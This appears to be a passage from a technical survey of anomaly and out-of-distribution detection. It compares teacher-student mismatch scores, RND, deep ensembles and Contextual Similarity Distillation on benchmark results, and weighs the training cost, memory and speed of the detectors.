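In *Transformaly*, Cohen and Avidan (2021) tested whether the mismatch adds useful information to a density model of the teacher's features. Their teacher is a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Each of its last ten blocks has its own student block, which learns to match that block's output on normal images. Each image therefore produces ten mismatches and the teacher's final feature vector. They fit one Gaussian to the mismatches and another to the feature vectors, then multiply the two likelihoods.

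The comparison used ten datasets, with one class at a time treated as normal and the others as anomalies. The table shows the AUROC for five of the datasets and the mean over all ten.

| Dataset | Features | Ten mismatches | Features + last mismatch | Features + ten mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 99.6% | 96.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Aerial photographs | 94.0% | 98.6% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
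| Chest X-rays | 97.1% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| Weather photographs | 81.1% | 94.3% | 82.2% | 94.3% |
| Mean of all ten | 92.7% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 95.1% |

Combining the features with all ten mismatches works better than using either alone on seven of the ten datasets, so the two seem to contain partly different information. But the features come only from the end of the network, while the mismatches cover ten blocks. On the weather photographs, the last three mismatches score 80.3%, slightly less than the features, and adding the other seven raises the score to 94.3%. The earlier blocks might have helped as much without any students. Fitting a Gaussian to those blocks' raw features would settle the question, but the ablation doesn't include this.

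Adding only the last block's mismatch is a fairer test, because that mismatch comes from nearly the same depth as the features. It improves the result on all ten datasets, which is better evidence that the student contributes something of its own, but the average gain is only 0.5 points.

The student also can't compensate for a teacher whose features don't distinguish the classes well. When Cohen and Avidan treated all but one of the aerial classes as normal, the full method's AUROC fell from 98.1% to 66.7%. They found that the teacher gives some pairs of classes nearly the same features. Nearest-neighbour search and a single Gaussian did about as badly on those features, at 66.7% and 65.7%.

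### RND against ensembles

Infinite-width theory predicts that RND and a deep ensemble measure the same variance, up to a constant factor. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart et al., 2025; published at ICLR 2026) compared the two in practice and proposed a third method of the same name (CSD).

CSD estimates the variance of an ensemble without training one. For very wide networks with suitable random starts, this variance equals the posterior variance given earlier in terms of the neural tangent kernel Θ:

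V(x) = Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x).

Computing the inverse directly is impractical for large datasets. But the subtracted term is exactly what a wide network would output at x after learning to predict, from each training input xᵢ, its similarity to x, Θ(xᵢ, x). With one training point at distance 1, the label is 0.61 and the network's output at x is 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37. The variance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, as in the earlier example.

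This would require a new training run for every x. CSD therefore trains one network g with two inputs, x and a context c, to predict Θ(x, c) for pairs of training inputs. The score of a new input is

Θ(x, x) − g(x, x).

In practice, Zanger and colleagues replace the full kernel with the dot product of the two inputs' features from a frozen random network. Like RND, CSD uses a random network as its reference, but its student learns similarities between inputs instead of raw outputs. The formula for V(x) is no longer exact, because the kernel is simplified and g must generalise to contexts absent from its training data.

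The researchers trained the detectors on one of four collections of small grey images (digits, letters, Japanese characters or clothes), then tested them on the other three and on distorted copies of the familiar images. The table gives the mean AUROC over all combinations.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3 | 92.3% |
| Ensemble of 15 | 94.0% |
| RND | 94.4% |
| CSD, training images as contexts | 96.6% |
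| CSD, with altered copies as contexts | 98.2% |
| CSD, with unfamiliar images as contexts | 98.6% |

RND and the ensemble of 15 are practically tied. RND does better on two of the four collections and worse on the other two, and its mean varies by 0.4 points between runs. The result doesn't test the theory directly, because the ensemble's members are classifiers, while the RND networks are smaller and the predictor is deeper than its target.

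CSD's lead of 2.2 points over RND is larger than the variation between runs. The last two rows are harder to interpret because the altered copies include changes in brightness and contrast, which also occur in the distorted test images, and the last version trains on unlabelled images from the unfamiliar collections. Zanger and colleagues also chose settings for all methods by their AUROC on unfamiliar collections, with clothes as the familiar images, which is a milder form of the problem with SimpleNet. This may slightly favour the single-model methods, because RND and CSD each had a second learning rate to tune and the ensembles did not.

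The researchers tested exploration in three versions of a maze in the video game *Doom*, where the program gets a reward only for reaching the goal. Only the program with CSD found the goal in all ten runs of each version. RND came closest, ahead of two methods using ensembles of ten networks. The researchers had tuned all the methods on one of these mazes.

### Training time, memory and speed

EfficientAD takes 20 minutes to train, while PatchCore only has to collect and select feature vectors. Nearest-neighbour detectors such as PatchCore are also easier to update. An engineer can add the vectors of a new normal variant, while a student would need more training. If a defective part got into the training set by mistake, the engineer can delete its vectors, but a student usually has to be retrained from scratch.

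The student has an advantage at inspection time because its size doesn't grow with the training set. According to Lendering and colleagues, AnomalyDINO stores about a million vectors per product for VisA. At 384 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, that takes about 1.5 gigabytes. SubspaceAD typically takes less than one megabyte per product because it stores only a mean and a set of directions.

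With a large pretrained network, however, the choice of score matters less for speed. SubspaceAD takes about 300 milliseconds per image on an H100 data-centre processor, including 226 for the DINOv2 network. *LUMIN* (2026) reports 75 to 77 milliseconds and 1.14 GiB of model memory for two detectors that use DINOv3. EfficientAD takes 4.5 milliseconds, so although the hardware and image sizes differ, a small teacher probably saves far more time than a simpler score.

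An ensemble of 15 requires training and running 15 networks, while RND adds a small predictor and target to one classifier. But the ensemble was also more accurate in the tests by Zanger and colleagues, correctly classifying 97.2% of familiar images, compared with 96.2% for the single classifier used with RND. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed at test time by distilling an ensemble into one network that predicts a range of probabilities for each class, but their method still requires training the ensemble first.
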